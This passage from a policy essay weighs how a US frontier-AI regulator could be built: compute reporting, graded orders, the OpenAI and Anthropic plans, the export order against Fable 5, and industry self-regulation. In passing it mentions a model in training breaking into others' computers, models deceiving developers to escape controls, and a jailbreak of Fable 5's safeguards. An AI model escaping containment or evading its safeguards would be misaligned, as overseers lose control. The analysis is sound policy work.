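A developer might split a training run among data centres owned by several companies, each of which might see only a job below the threshold. A single owner could easily add up the total. Heim and colleagues reply that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. To hide a run of 10²⁷ FLOP from a threshold of 10²⁶, a developer would need more than ten providers, and few companies have enough chips.

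That reply is weaker for a developer that only slightly exceeds the threshold, since it could split a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP between two providers without either noticing. A developer could also train for a few weeks with one provider and then move the partly trained model to another. The regulator would therefore need to combine reports from all providers and track how fast each customer used compute, as well as the total.

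A training threshold also misses the compute that developers use to run finished models, as OpenAI's o1 showed. Providers can probably recognise this kind of use when it is large, so a regulator could ask for each big customer's total compute, whatever the purpose. But the total would not show what the models were doing, since hundreds of agents attacking another company's computers might use no more compute than the same number writing software.

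Some of the largest developers own their data centres, so no independent provider could contradict them if they under-reported their training. Heim and colleagues suggest inspections and protection for whistleblowers in these cases. A chip registry would help too, because chip makers would report their sales separately.

Belfield describes a further check in which an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with undeclared work. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was doing. An honest developer might still have to explain why chips that were broken or switched off did not answer.

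Customers may object that a provider's records reveal their business. A rival who learned of a sudden rise in a company's chip use could guess that a new model was coming. Heim and colleagues would limit the checks to the few companies that use enormous amounts of compute, and have providers pass on details only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would protect ordinary customers well, but the largest developers would still have to trust both the provider and the regulator with sensitive information.

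Foreign customers have more reason to worry, because their information could reach the American government. In 2022 it used a surveillance law to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could send information about customers in allied countries to those customers' own governments, which would then share some of it with the American government. Customers who still objected could move to a country with no monitoring. The United States and its allies could refuse to sell advanced chips to such countries, but this would work only while nobody else could supply chips that were nearly as good.

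## What should it be able to order?

A regulator that finds a problem through inspections or chip records needs to be able to issue an order proportionate to the problem. British financial regulators can ban a designated cloud company from serving banks, but they are unlikely to do so because a ban would cause so much damage. An AI regulator that could only ban models would have the same difficulty.

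The proposals contain eight main kinds of order. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe, with terms that a statute might set. The time limits are illustrative, since most proposals leave them open.

| Order | Trigger | Evidence needed | Time limit | Appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand over information | A question about a covered risk | None, but the request must state its purpose | 10 working days to answer, or 24 hours in an emergency | A judge can narrow the request |
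| Run a test | A new model, a major change or an incident | A gap in the existing tests | 30 days | A second official, then a court |
| Fix a flaw | A test or incident exposes a weakness | A demonstration that the company can repeat | Days or weeks, depending on severity | A technical panel within a week |
| Delay a release | A missing, inadequate or failed test | A written finding | 30 days, renewable once | A fast-track court |
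| Restrict use | The company has not fixed a serious flaw in a released model | Proof of the flaw, and reasons why a milder order would not work | 60 days, then a fresh decision | A fast-track court |
| Withdraw a model | Severe risk remains despite safeguards | An independent evaluation, or strong signs of imminent harm | 7 days, unless a court extends it | An automatic hearing |
| Halt training | A model in training breaks out of its test environment, or the developer had no permission to train it | Logs or compute records | 72 hours, unless a court extends it | An automatic hearing |
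| Revoke a licence | Repeated or deliberate violations | A full record, after a hearing | Until the company qualifies again | A full appeal before the order takes effect |

The more harm a mistaken order would do, the more evidence the regulator needs before issuing it. An unnecessary request for records wastes a few days of work for a few employees, whereas wrongly withdrawing a model deprives every customer of a service.

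Expiry dates matter because officials have little reason to revisit an order that lasts indefinitely. Appeals also have to be fast, because a court ruling that takes a year is of little use to a company whose model will be out of date in six months.

The ranking is only approximate. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so they can usually stop a training run and resume it later. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, a 72-hour halt would waste about $14 million. Withdrawing the model behind the assistant that 400 hospitals use could do far more harm, because the hospitals could not replace it quickly.

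Some governments already have powers at the severe end of this range. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to order the withdrawal of a general-purpose model. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would allow American officials to order a shutdown only in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Officials with only an emergency power could not require a test or a repair before the emergency.

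### The OpenAI and Anthropic plans

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal law. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that once CAISI, the federal testing centre, has enough staff and equipment, it should evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them, then decide whether to release the model.

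Anthropic's proposal would require developers to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Developers would publish a report on these risks at least every six months, and an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted version would publish a review.

A government agency could act if it found any of four violations: the developer failed to complete the required reports or evaluations; the evaluator lacked independence or skill; the evaluator lacked enough time or access; or the company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use.

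| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who evaluates the model? | CAISI, before public release | The developer and an independent evaluator; a government agency might do it later |
| Can the government block it? | No | Yes, under some of the options offered |
| What if the evaluation is late? | The developer can release without penalty | The agency can treat this as a violation |
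| When must developers report serious incidents? | No deadline given | Within 15 days of discovery |
| What happens to state laws on the same risks? | Federal law overrides them | Federal law overrides them only if it is at least as strong |

Anthropic's plan is weaker than its chief executive's description of it. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the release of unsafe models should be "blocked or reversed", but the plan offers lawmakers a range of options and suggests they could start with a lighter one. The fourth violation it lists concerns models "as deployed", and its ban applies to "further" models. Read literally, the plan could let a dangerous model reach customers before the agency acted. Congress would need to state clearly that models must be evaluated before they are deployed.

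Another option in Anthropic's plan would forbid the regulator to act on its own view of the risk. This would make it harder for officials to punish a company for political reasons. But if the evaluator missed a danger that intelligence agencies knew about, the regulator could do nothing until somebody else found it. A better compromise might let the regulator act on its own evidence for a few days and then require it to persuade a court. Anthropic proposes something similar for imminent catastrophic risks.

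*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary published by the Institute for Security and Technology, identifies a more serious weakness in OpenAI's plan. The requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. If five developers each submitted a model in the same month and CAISI could test only three in time, the other two could release theirs untested. A draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year, and Khan expects the cost of expert staff to be a tighter limit than computing power. She suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a short extension instead of automatic permission to release the model.

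Khan also warns against cancelling state laws before the federal system works. California already enforces its transparency law, while the tests OpenAI's plan depends on may take years to develop. Congress could avoid a gap by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI is ready.

Neither plan would clearly have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. OpenAI's plan covers serious incidents involving "deployed" models, and the model behind the breach was still in training. Anthropic's definition includes loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also includes models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A regulator would need a broader definition that covered a model entering somebody else's computer without permission, whatever the harm.

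In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. It also predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to protect its own position. Three months later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. Their draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

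### Permission before training

Some proposals would require the regulator's approval before a model is trained. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 paper by Cole Salvador, describes two approvals for the largest projects, one before training and one before deployment. ControlAI's plan would require separate licences to train powerful models, run large data centres and put a model to major new uses.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that could outperform people at most intellectual tasks, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need authorisation to develop certain advanced models and approval to deploy them. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified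 or disabled. Companies could lose their authorisation, and individuals who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

Landes writes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* that the bill would pause models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until the review system was working. Commercial models such as xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 are already well above that level, so the pause would affect successors to ordinary products.

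The best argument for requiring approval before training is that some harm, such as the Hugging Face breach, occurs before release. But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so the regulator would have to judge the developer's plans, such as how the company would isolate the model, who would monitor it and what would make the company stop.

A training licence could make up for some of this ignorance by requiring tests during training. If the developer had to stop and test the model after every 10²⁶ FLOP, a run on the 100,000 chips in the earlier example would reach a checkpoint about every 29 days. If the second checkpoint showed that the model was unexpectedly good at hacking, the regulator could order stronger isolation before training resumed. These checks would still miss a danger that developed and caused harm between two checkpoints.

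### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order expressly created no mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to take two models off the market.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June ordering the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including those it employed. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply.

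Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It said this affected hundreds of millions of people. Users could still use its older models.

The letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. It lets Commerce tell a company privately, without public consultation, that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, Commerce had regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the letter was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

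The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet applied to every foreign national. The letter also did not explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible.

It was also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Fable 5's users send questions and receive answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Giving a foreign employee the weights would probably count as an export, but Commerce had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could argue that a foreign company might use millions of answers to train a copy of the model. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that engineers can sometimes work out an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on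 a computer, yet the rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. On 23 June, a lawsuit challenged Commerce's authority on similar grounds.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's account. He said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The company replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find.

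Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave more evidence for the company's side. Amazon's researchers had used the technique to find several software flaws, and in one case the model had written code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that every other model it tried could write code to exploit the same flaw, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. This is strong evidence if accurate, but it comes from the company whose product was at stake. The government has published no comparable account of its own tests.

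Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out a case for acting quickly. If officials believed that foreigners could obtain dangerous hacking abilities, it made sense to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. This is a reasonable defence of the first few days of the suspension, but it is less convincing for the following two weeks, when officials could have run the same prompts on other models.

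On 26 June, the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. A letter quoted by Tech Policy Press also exempted their foreign employees. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

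### What a statutory procedure would have changed

If a statute had authorised the orders listed earlier, the government would probably have started by ordering Anthropic to fix the flaw. Officials would have had to give Anthropic the demonstration and explain why it was dangerous. If Anthropic had refused, a technical panel could have tried the technique on several models within a week. Most customers would have kept their access in the meantime.

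If officials feared immediate harm, they could have restricted Fable 5's cybersecurity functions for everyone. An order based on nationality did not fit the danger, since an American criminal could have used the same technique. It also risked excluding some of the Anthropic researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Under a seven-day limit on withdrawal, the government would have had to go before a judge by 19 June. The judge could have asked why the government had singled out Fable 5 if other models had the same abilities. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans for similar export controls on comparable models. According to DW, the government did ask OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, but did not order it to.

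Neither developer's plan would clearly have let the government withdraw Fable 5. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could only have recommended changes. Under the strictest version of Anthropic's, an agency could have acted only if one of the four violations had occurred, and there is no public evidence of any. A statute that gave officials a short emergency power would have helped them more than either plan. Congress would also have to limit the use of export law for this purpose, or officials could use it to avoid the new procedure.

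### Why weak tests make these decisions harder

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how to measure the seriousness of a safeguard failure, for which there was no agreed standard. Researchers found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards within days of launch, although the safeguards had withstood thousands of hours of testing by the American and British governments, outside groups and Anthropic's own staff.

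Anthropic and several partners have begun to draft a shared scale for rating techniques that bypass safeguards. It would score each technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. With a shared scale, officials and companies could at least see where they disagreed.

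Tests also become less useful as models improve. Suppose a regulator uses 200 hacking tasks, and last year's model solved 196. A new model that solves 199 looks only slightly better, but it might be able to carry out much harder attacks that the test does not include. Researchers call such a test saturated. The regulator would need harder tasks before the next model arrived, and would have to keep them secret so that developers could not train their models on the answers.

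If a model refuses all 1,000 dangerous requests in a random sample, a common statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 1,000. With 10 million similar requests a day, that could still allow 30,000 daily failures. Attackers also look for wording that works, so a random sample doesn't represent their requests.

Some dangers have no accepted test. Khan includes loss of control and AI systems' ability to improve themselves among them, although both are central to OpenAI's plan. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the tests with developers, using data they supply. Khan warns that whoever designs a test effectively decides what counts as dangerous. The regulator should therefore publish its methods and have independent researchers check them.

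Progress in AI can make testing harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that it was getting harder to understand why models behave as they do.

A test result applies only to the system tested. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same underlying model but very different safeguards, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a classifier it did not have in June. Giving a model access to a web browser or a company's email can also change what it can do. An approval should therefore name the safeguards and tools as well as the model, and state which changes require a new test. Anthropic proposes requiring developers to publish a new report when they release a materially more capable model or materially weaken a model's safeguards.

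### Approving a model or a company's methods

Under pass-or-fail approval, the regulator tests a model and decides whether the company can release it. The public can understand this rule, and a company cannot satisfy it just by writing an impressive safety policy. But a company might update its model every week. If the regulator ran a one-month test on every update, most versions would be obsolete before their tests finished.

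The alternative is to approve how a developer manages risk. The regulator would examine how the developer tests its models, who can stop a release and how it monitors internal use. The developer could then make routine updates without separate approval, but would have to report any result above an agreed danger level and wait for the regulator's decision. This would cover training and internal use as well as public products.

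Officials could approve a dangerous model because its paperwork is good. OpenAI's plan includes annual audits of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. Khan points out that these audits do not check whether a developer's public reports are complete or whether its redactions were justified. A company could also pass by following a lax framework.

The two approaches work best together. The regulator could approve a company's methods for routine changes and decide separately on any model much more capable than its predecessors. A few failures, such as a missing test or evidence that thieves could easily steal the weights, should block a release whatever the company's general record.

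### The cost of a wrong decision

Because dangerous models may be rare, even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous, and the test classifies both safe and dangerous models correctly 90 percent of the time. In an average year, it would probably flag the dangerous model, but it would also flag about two of the 19 safe ones. Roughly two out of three blocked models would therefore be safe.

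If the regulator blocked only models that failed two independent tests of this quality, it would block fewer safe models, and about four out of five blocked models would be dangerous. But its chance of missing the dangerous model would rise from 10 percent to 19 percent. Two tests based on the same methods would also tend to be wrong about the same models, so the improvement would be smaller. A sensible rule would allow a brief delay after one failed test and a longer block after a second.

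Delay has a cost too. Suppose a new model would bring its users $20 million of benefits a day. A 30-day delay, the length of the review that Hassabis has proposed, would cost them $600 million. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to reduce the chance of a $300 billion catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can estimate such probabilities that precisely, but the calculation shows why a small risk can justify a short delay.

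Blocking a model can also make people less safe. The Fable 5 order took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find weaknesses in their own computers. The government exempted these organisations two weeks later, but a good order would have exempted them from the start.

Whether a company can undo a release matters as much as the size of the risk. If a regulator mistakenly allows a model that runs on the company's own servers, the company can still switch it off, but it cannot recall published weights. The regulator should therefore demand stronger evidence of safety before a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model than before it offers the same model as an online service.

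### Foreign and open-weight models

An American regulator could fine a company in California, but it would have much less control over one in Beijing. It could still impose legal obligations on businesses in the United States that offer that company's models.

Cloud companies are the obvious first target for orders. Thomas's plan includes a registry of cleared models, where cloud companies could look up which models they were allowed to host. If the law required them to check it, a foreign developer that wanted American customers would have to submit its model for testing. If a model later proved dangerous, the regulator could remove it from the registry, and every large host would have to stop offering it.

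A registry would be easier to enforce for exact copies of well-known models than for altered ones. A host could recognise an exact copy of an open-weight model from a digital fingerprint of its files, but retraining the model even slightly would change the fingerprint. Hosts normally cannot inspect customers' code, so they would then mostly have to rely on what the user told them.

Governments can also apply pressure through their purchasing. OpenAI proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. That would affect foreign companies that want government customers, but not criminals or most private users.

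Countries could also recognise one another's tests. If Britain's AI Security Institute had already evaluated a model, the American regulator might accept the results and test only what the institute had not. This would save scarce experts' time and spare developers from repeating the same test in ten countries. But developers might then seek approval from the most lenient country, so each regulator would need to keep the right to examine a model itself.

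None of these measures would stop someone from downloading an open-weight model and running it on a private computer. Many large models can run on a single server with eight advanced chips, far below the level at which cloud companies would start checking a customer. A criminal could also rent a server in a country that ignored the registry.

In the Fable 5 dispute, Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that, in Anthropic's tests, reproduced the disputed demonstration. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so if the tests were accurate, anyone with suitable hardware could have done the same throughout the 18 days of the order. A regulator might still gain valuable time by controlling the most advanced models if open-weight developers took months to catch up. Hospitals, banks and software companies could use that time to repair their systems, and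 OpenAI and Anthropic want the government to pay for more of this defensive work.

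## Should it be a government agency or an industry-funded body?

Congress could have a government agency issue these orders and supervise developers day to day, or it could make developers pay for a private body to do so under an agency's control. The heads of the leading AI companies disagree about this. Amodei favours an agency, Hassabis favours an industry-funded body, and Altman wanted an American-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

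### How a self-regulatory organisation works

Any brokerage that deals with the American public must join FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms. A new rule usually starts with FINRA's staff, goes to its board and takes effect only after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves it. FINRA's examiners inspect members and can bring cases that end in fines, suspension or expulsion. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

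The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) does similar work for the high-voltage electricity grid. Its standards bind the companies that own, operate or use the grid, and it can fine those that break them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises NERC and can approve a standard or send it back.

FERC and the SEC have different powers when an SRO is slow to act. According to Thomas, FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a specific matter, but cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. If FERC thought that power stations were badly prepared for extreme cold, it could demand a standard and reject each weak draft, but it could not write its own. The SEC, by contrast, can add to or delete from FINRA's rules itself.

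Supporters of an SRO for AI expect industry experts to write rules faster than officials could. They also point out that a private body can pay higher salaries than the civil service.

### Three plans from the summer of 2026

Thomas proposed an SRO for AI in April 2026, and better-known plans soon followed. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO). A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model, which Google would define at first by the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold and later by the model's capabilities. Each member would publish its own safety framework, confirm before each major release that it had followed the framework, and hire an outside auditor to check this every year.

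These requirements are mild. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) describes the audits as voluntary. Companies could respond to the auditor's findings and plan corrections before the report was final, and the report would go to the FARO in confidence. Auditors might test the models directly, but only once the FARO had its own standards.

Google supports its plan with a long list of precedents, not all of which fit well. The list includes the American Medical Association, although state medical boards, not the association, license doctors. A critic writing for Tech Policy Press argues that Google is also helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Under Google's plan, the special regulator would deal with threats to national security and public safety, while existing laws, amended where necessary, would cover chatbots, jobs and privacy.

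Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, went further than Google. Developers would share their models with a standards body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, American or foreign, open or closed, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones without the developers' help. The 30 days match the period of early government access in President Trump's June executive order, which an earlier draft had set at 90 days, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

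Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He did not explain what would trigger a slowdown, who would decide on it or how anyone would check compliance. Rivals who agree to hold back their products normally risk breaking competition law, which is one reason Thomas wants Congress to exempt safety coordination from it. Each company would also want proof that the others had slowed down, so the body would need the kind of compute records described earlier.

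Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the third plan, which became public three days after Hassabis's essay. He was worried about AI-led cyberattacks on banks. Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that the regulator would answer to the SEC and that Wall Street and Silicon Valley would help set its standards. It was unclear what tests the regulator would run or who would pay for it. It was also unclear what the SEC would do, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a listed company.

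### What became of the plans

Hassabis wanted the new body in operation "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). His plan drew early praise from Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella.

By September Musk had changed his mind, or at least objected to the details. He, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang each spoke to Trump about an industry-funded regulator. They were concerned about who would run it and thought it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to create it, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Officials had circulated a draft executive order for an SRO, but it went no further, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Bessent himself told a House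 committee in September that the large labs must not gain "regulatory capture", meaning control over their own regulator, according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

No such body existed by December. In September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord. It kept the outside auditors, which were also part of Google's plan, but not the compulsory tests that Hassabis wanted.

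The idea could still return. Jay Clayton, who chaired the SEC during Trump's first term, now leads the president's Super Intelligence Force, which is drawing up recommendations on AI oversight. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, the group has 120 days from its creation on 4 October, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton has pointed to the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models for managing risk.

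Congress may be less receptive. Senator Warren said in December that Nvidia's troubles showed why technology billionaires cannot reliably police themselves, according to AP. In an open letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards.

### How Thomas would design the body

Thomas tries to answer such critics through the design of the SRO's board. Independent governors, who could have no material business relationship with a member, would outnumber industry governors by two or three. FINRA's board, for comparison, has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Members would elect the industry governors, so no company would own a seat, although each founding company might need one at first. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove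 them.

A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents. Thomas wants people whom both sides respect. But on a board like FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could block a candidate even if every independent was in favour. Developers could use this power to keep out their toughest critics, and after a few rounds of appointments the independent majority might consist of people the industry was comfortable with.

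The small number of developers makes this risk greater than at FINRA, where even a large brokerage is one member among thousands. There are only five to ten frontier developers, so ten industry seats could give each one a seat, with or without elections. Some companies also own stakes in others. Google owns part of Anthropic, for instance, so the two might vote together, as Musk and his allies feared.

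Thomas would give the supervisor the rule-making powers of both FERC and the SEC. It could ask the SRO to propose a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the proposal was inadequate. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, it might have given the SRO 90 days to propose a rule on isolating models during hacking tests. If the proposed rule had only encouraged isolation, the supervisor could have made it compulsory. To prevent abuse, the supervisor could change rules only on subjects listed in the statute, and would have to give reasons that a court could review.

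The SRO's enforcement staff would audit developers throughout a model's life and would be separate from the staff who design the tests. Even models meant only for the developer's internal use would have to pass safety evaluations. The SRO would try to settle disputes before holding a formal hearing. A developer that lost could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court. The supervisor could also enforce the rules directly, and would normally handle large fines and the suspension of released models.

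Because three appeals could take so long, the statute would have to state whether a developer could release a disputed model in the meantime. Allowing release would let a reckless company use the appeals to delay enforcement, but forbidding it might make a careful company lose its whole market because of a mistaken finding.

Thomas expects members to support enforcement because they want their rivals scrutinised. This seems likely for rules that burden some companies more than others. It is less likely for a rule that burdens all of them about equally, such as a long review before release, since every member would gain if the SRO applied it loosely. The supervisor would have to watch the enforcement of those rules most closely.

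Each developer would also appoint safety officers. The officers would together form a committee that could warn the board directly, as a technical committee at NERC does. The SRO might license these officers, which would give them a professional reason to refuse to sign a misleading evaluation.

### Would a private board be safer from the president?

Thomas's most original argument concerns *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about the president's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission. He reads the decision as allowing presidents to remove the heads of independent agencies at will. If so, the president could dismiss the leaders of an AI agency but not the governors of a private board.

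The argument is right that the governors' jobs would be protected, but their decisions would be less independent than it implies. The president could still control the supervisor. The budget and every rule would need the supervisor's approval, and it could veto candidates for the board. A president who disliked safety rules could have the supervisor withhold approval. Thomas concedes that the supervisor would always follow the party in power. His board would mainly protect the staff, who could keep testing models and recording the results under a hostile administration.

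Even that protection could face a legal challenge. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down part of the job protection for members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, another of Google's precedents. That board is formally a private non-profit, but the SEC appoints its members and dismissed its chairman in 2021. Thomas's governors would mostly choose their own successors, which is safer. But the statute would have to name the first independent governors, or a committee that included government representatives would have to choose them, and opponents could argue that this made them government officers too.

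The Constitution also limits what a private body can do by itself. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, an SRO's rules cannot take effect without government approval, and Thomas notes that some courts also expect the supervisor to be able to edit them. In 2022, for example, a federal appeals court struck down the law behind a new horse racing authority because the FTC could approve or reject the authority's rules but not change them. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC that power.

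Similar limits apply to enforcement. In 2024 another appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body might likewise have to wait for its supervisor to review an order before it could force a developer out of the market.

These limits weaken the case for using an SRO to protect regulation from presidential control. The more control the supervisor has over the SRO, the more likely the SRO is to survive a court challenge, but the more easily a president can direct its work.

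### Which agency should supervise it?

Thomas finds fault with every candidate. The SEC has the most experience with SROs but no technical staff or security clearances for testing biological or cyber threats. The FTC and the Federal Communications Commission have political baggage. Treasury lacks related technical work, the Energy Department has no regulatory culture, and committees such as the Financial Stability Oversight Council are cumbersome. A new agency would inherit the fewest problems but could take years to create.

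He therefore chooses the Commerce Department, even though it tends to promote industry, because CAISI is already part of it. He would move CAISI's testing of new models to a new supervisor and leave its work on standards with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Google would accept Commerce, Treasury or Energy.

Commerce's recent record is not reassuring. It gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to comply with the Fable 5 order, but took seventeen months after visiting Megaspeed to blacklist it. The SEC might be no more independent. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) quotes Trump saying that the SEC's chairman would soon make the president's preferred name for AI mandatory. The remark may come to nothing, but it suggests that Trump expects the agency to follow his wishes.

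### The case for doing it directly

*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, by Steele (2026) for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, accepts a narrow role for SROs but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. Thomas's design lends some support to this view. The supervisor in his design would have to judge the SRO's rules, write better ones when necessary and take over serious cases. It would need its own experts to do this, so the government would still have to build a capable agency.

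Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give an agency the same advantages as an SRO, including industry funding and freedom from civil-service pay scales, but he claims it has never done so. That claim is too strong, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, funds itself with fees from those banks and sets its own pay, though its salaries are far below those at AI companies.

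Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill under which private evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would regularly review developers. Commerce could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would create a much weaker regulator than the aviation-style one that Amodei has called for.

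Under Representative Jayapal's plan, any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller companies, Broadband Breakfast reports. Charters would need renewal every ten years. Elected politicians would be directly responsible for decisions about the largest companies, but a company's survival could depend on who controlled Congress when its charter came up for a vote.

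### The problem of paying your own examiner

In their Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that a self-regulatory organisation could work but worry about industry funding. They compare this funding model to that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that turned mortgages into securities paid the agencies to rate them, and could take their business to whichever agency gave the most generous ratings. Many securities with the highest ratings later failed.

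The comparison only partly fits an SRO. If every developer had to pay a charge to a single body, none could punish it by moving to a competitor. Developers would instead exert influence through the board. Nguyen and colleagues call this danger "composition drift", where board members who are supposed to represent the public gradually acquire conflicting interests.

One proposal separates three jobs. A standards group would define "safe" and "tested" without funding from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that develops AI benchmarks. Independent institutions would then evaluate the models. These might include RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, alongside a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

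If an evaluator found that a model could help someone attack a power grid, its developer could not have softened the definition of a dangerous result beforehand by threatening to cut the standards group's budget. Nguyen and colleagues would tie several years of funding to guaranteed access, including to models in internal use, so that a company could not withdraw after a bad result. They would also reserve seats for allied governments, which might otherwise distrust an American body funded by American companies.

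The plan protects the evidence better than Thomas's, but does not settle who would act on it. Three sets of institutions could also blame one another for a mistake. If the evaluators missed a dangerous ability, they might blame the standards, and the standards group might blame the tools. A government regulator would still have to decide whether to block the model and be accountable for that decision.

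### Private regulators that compete for clients

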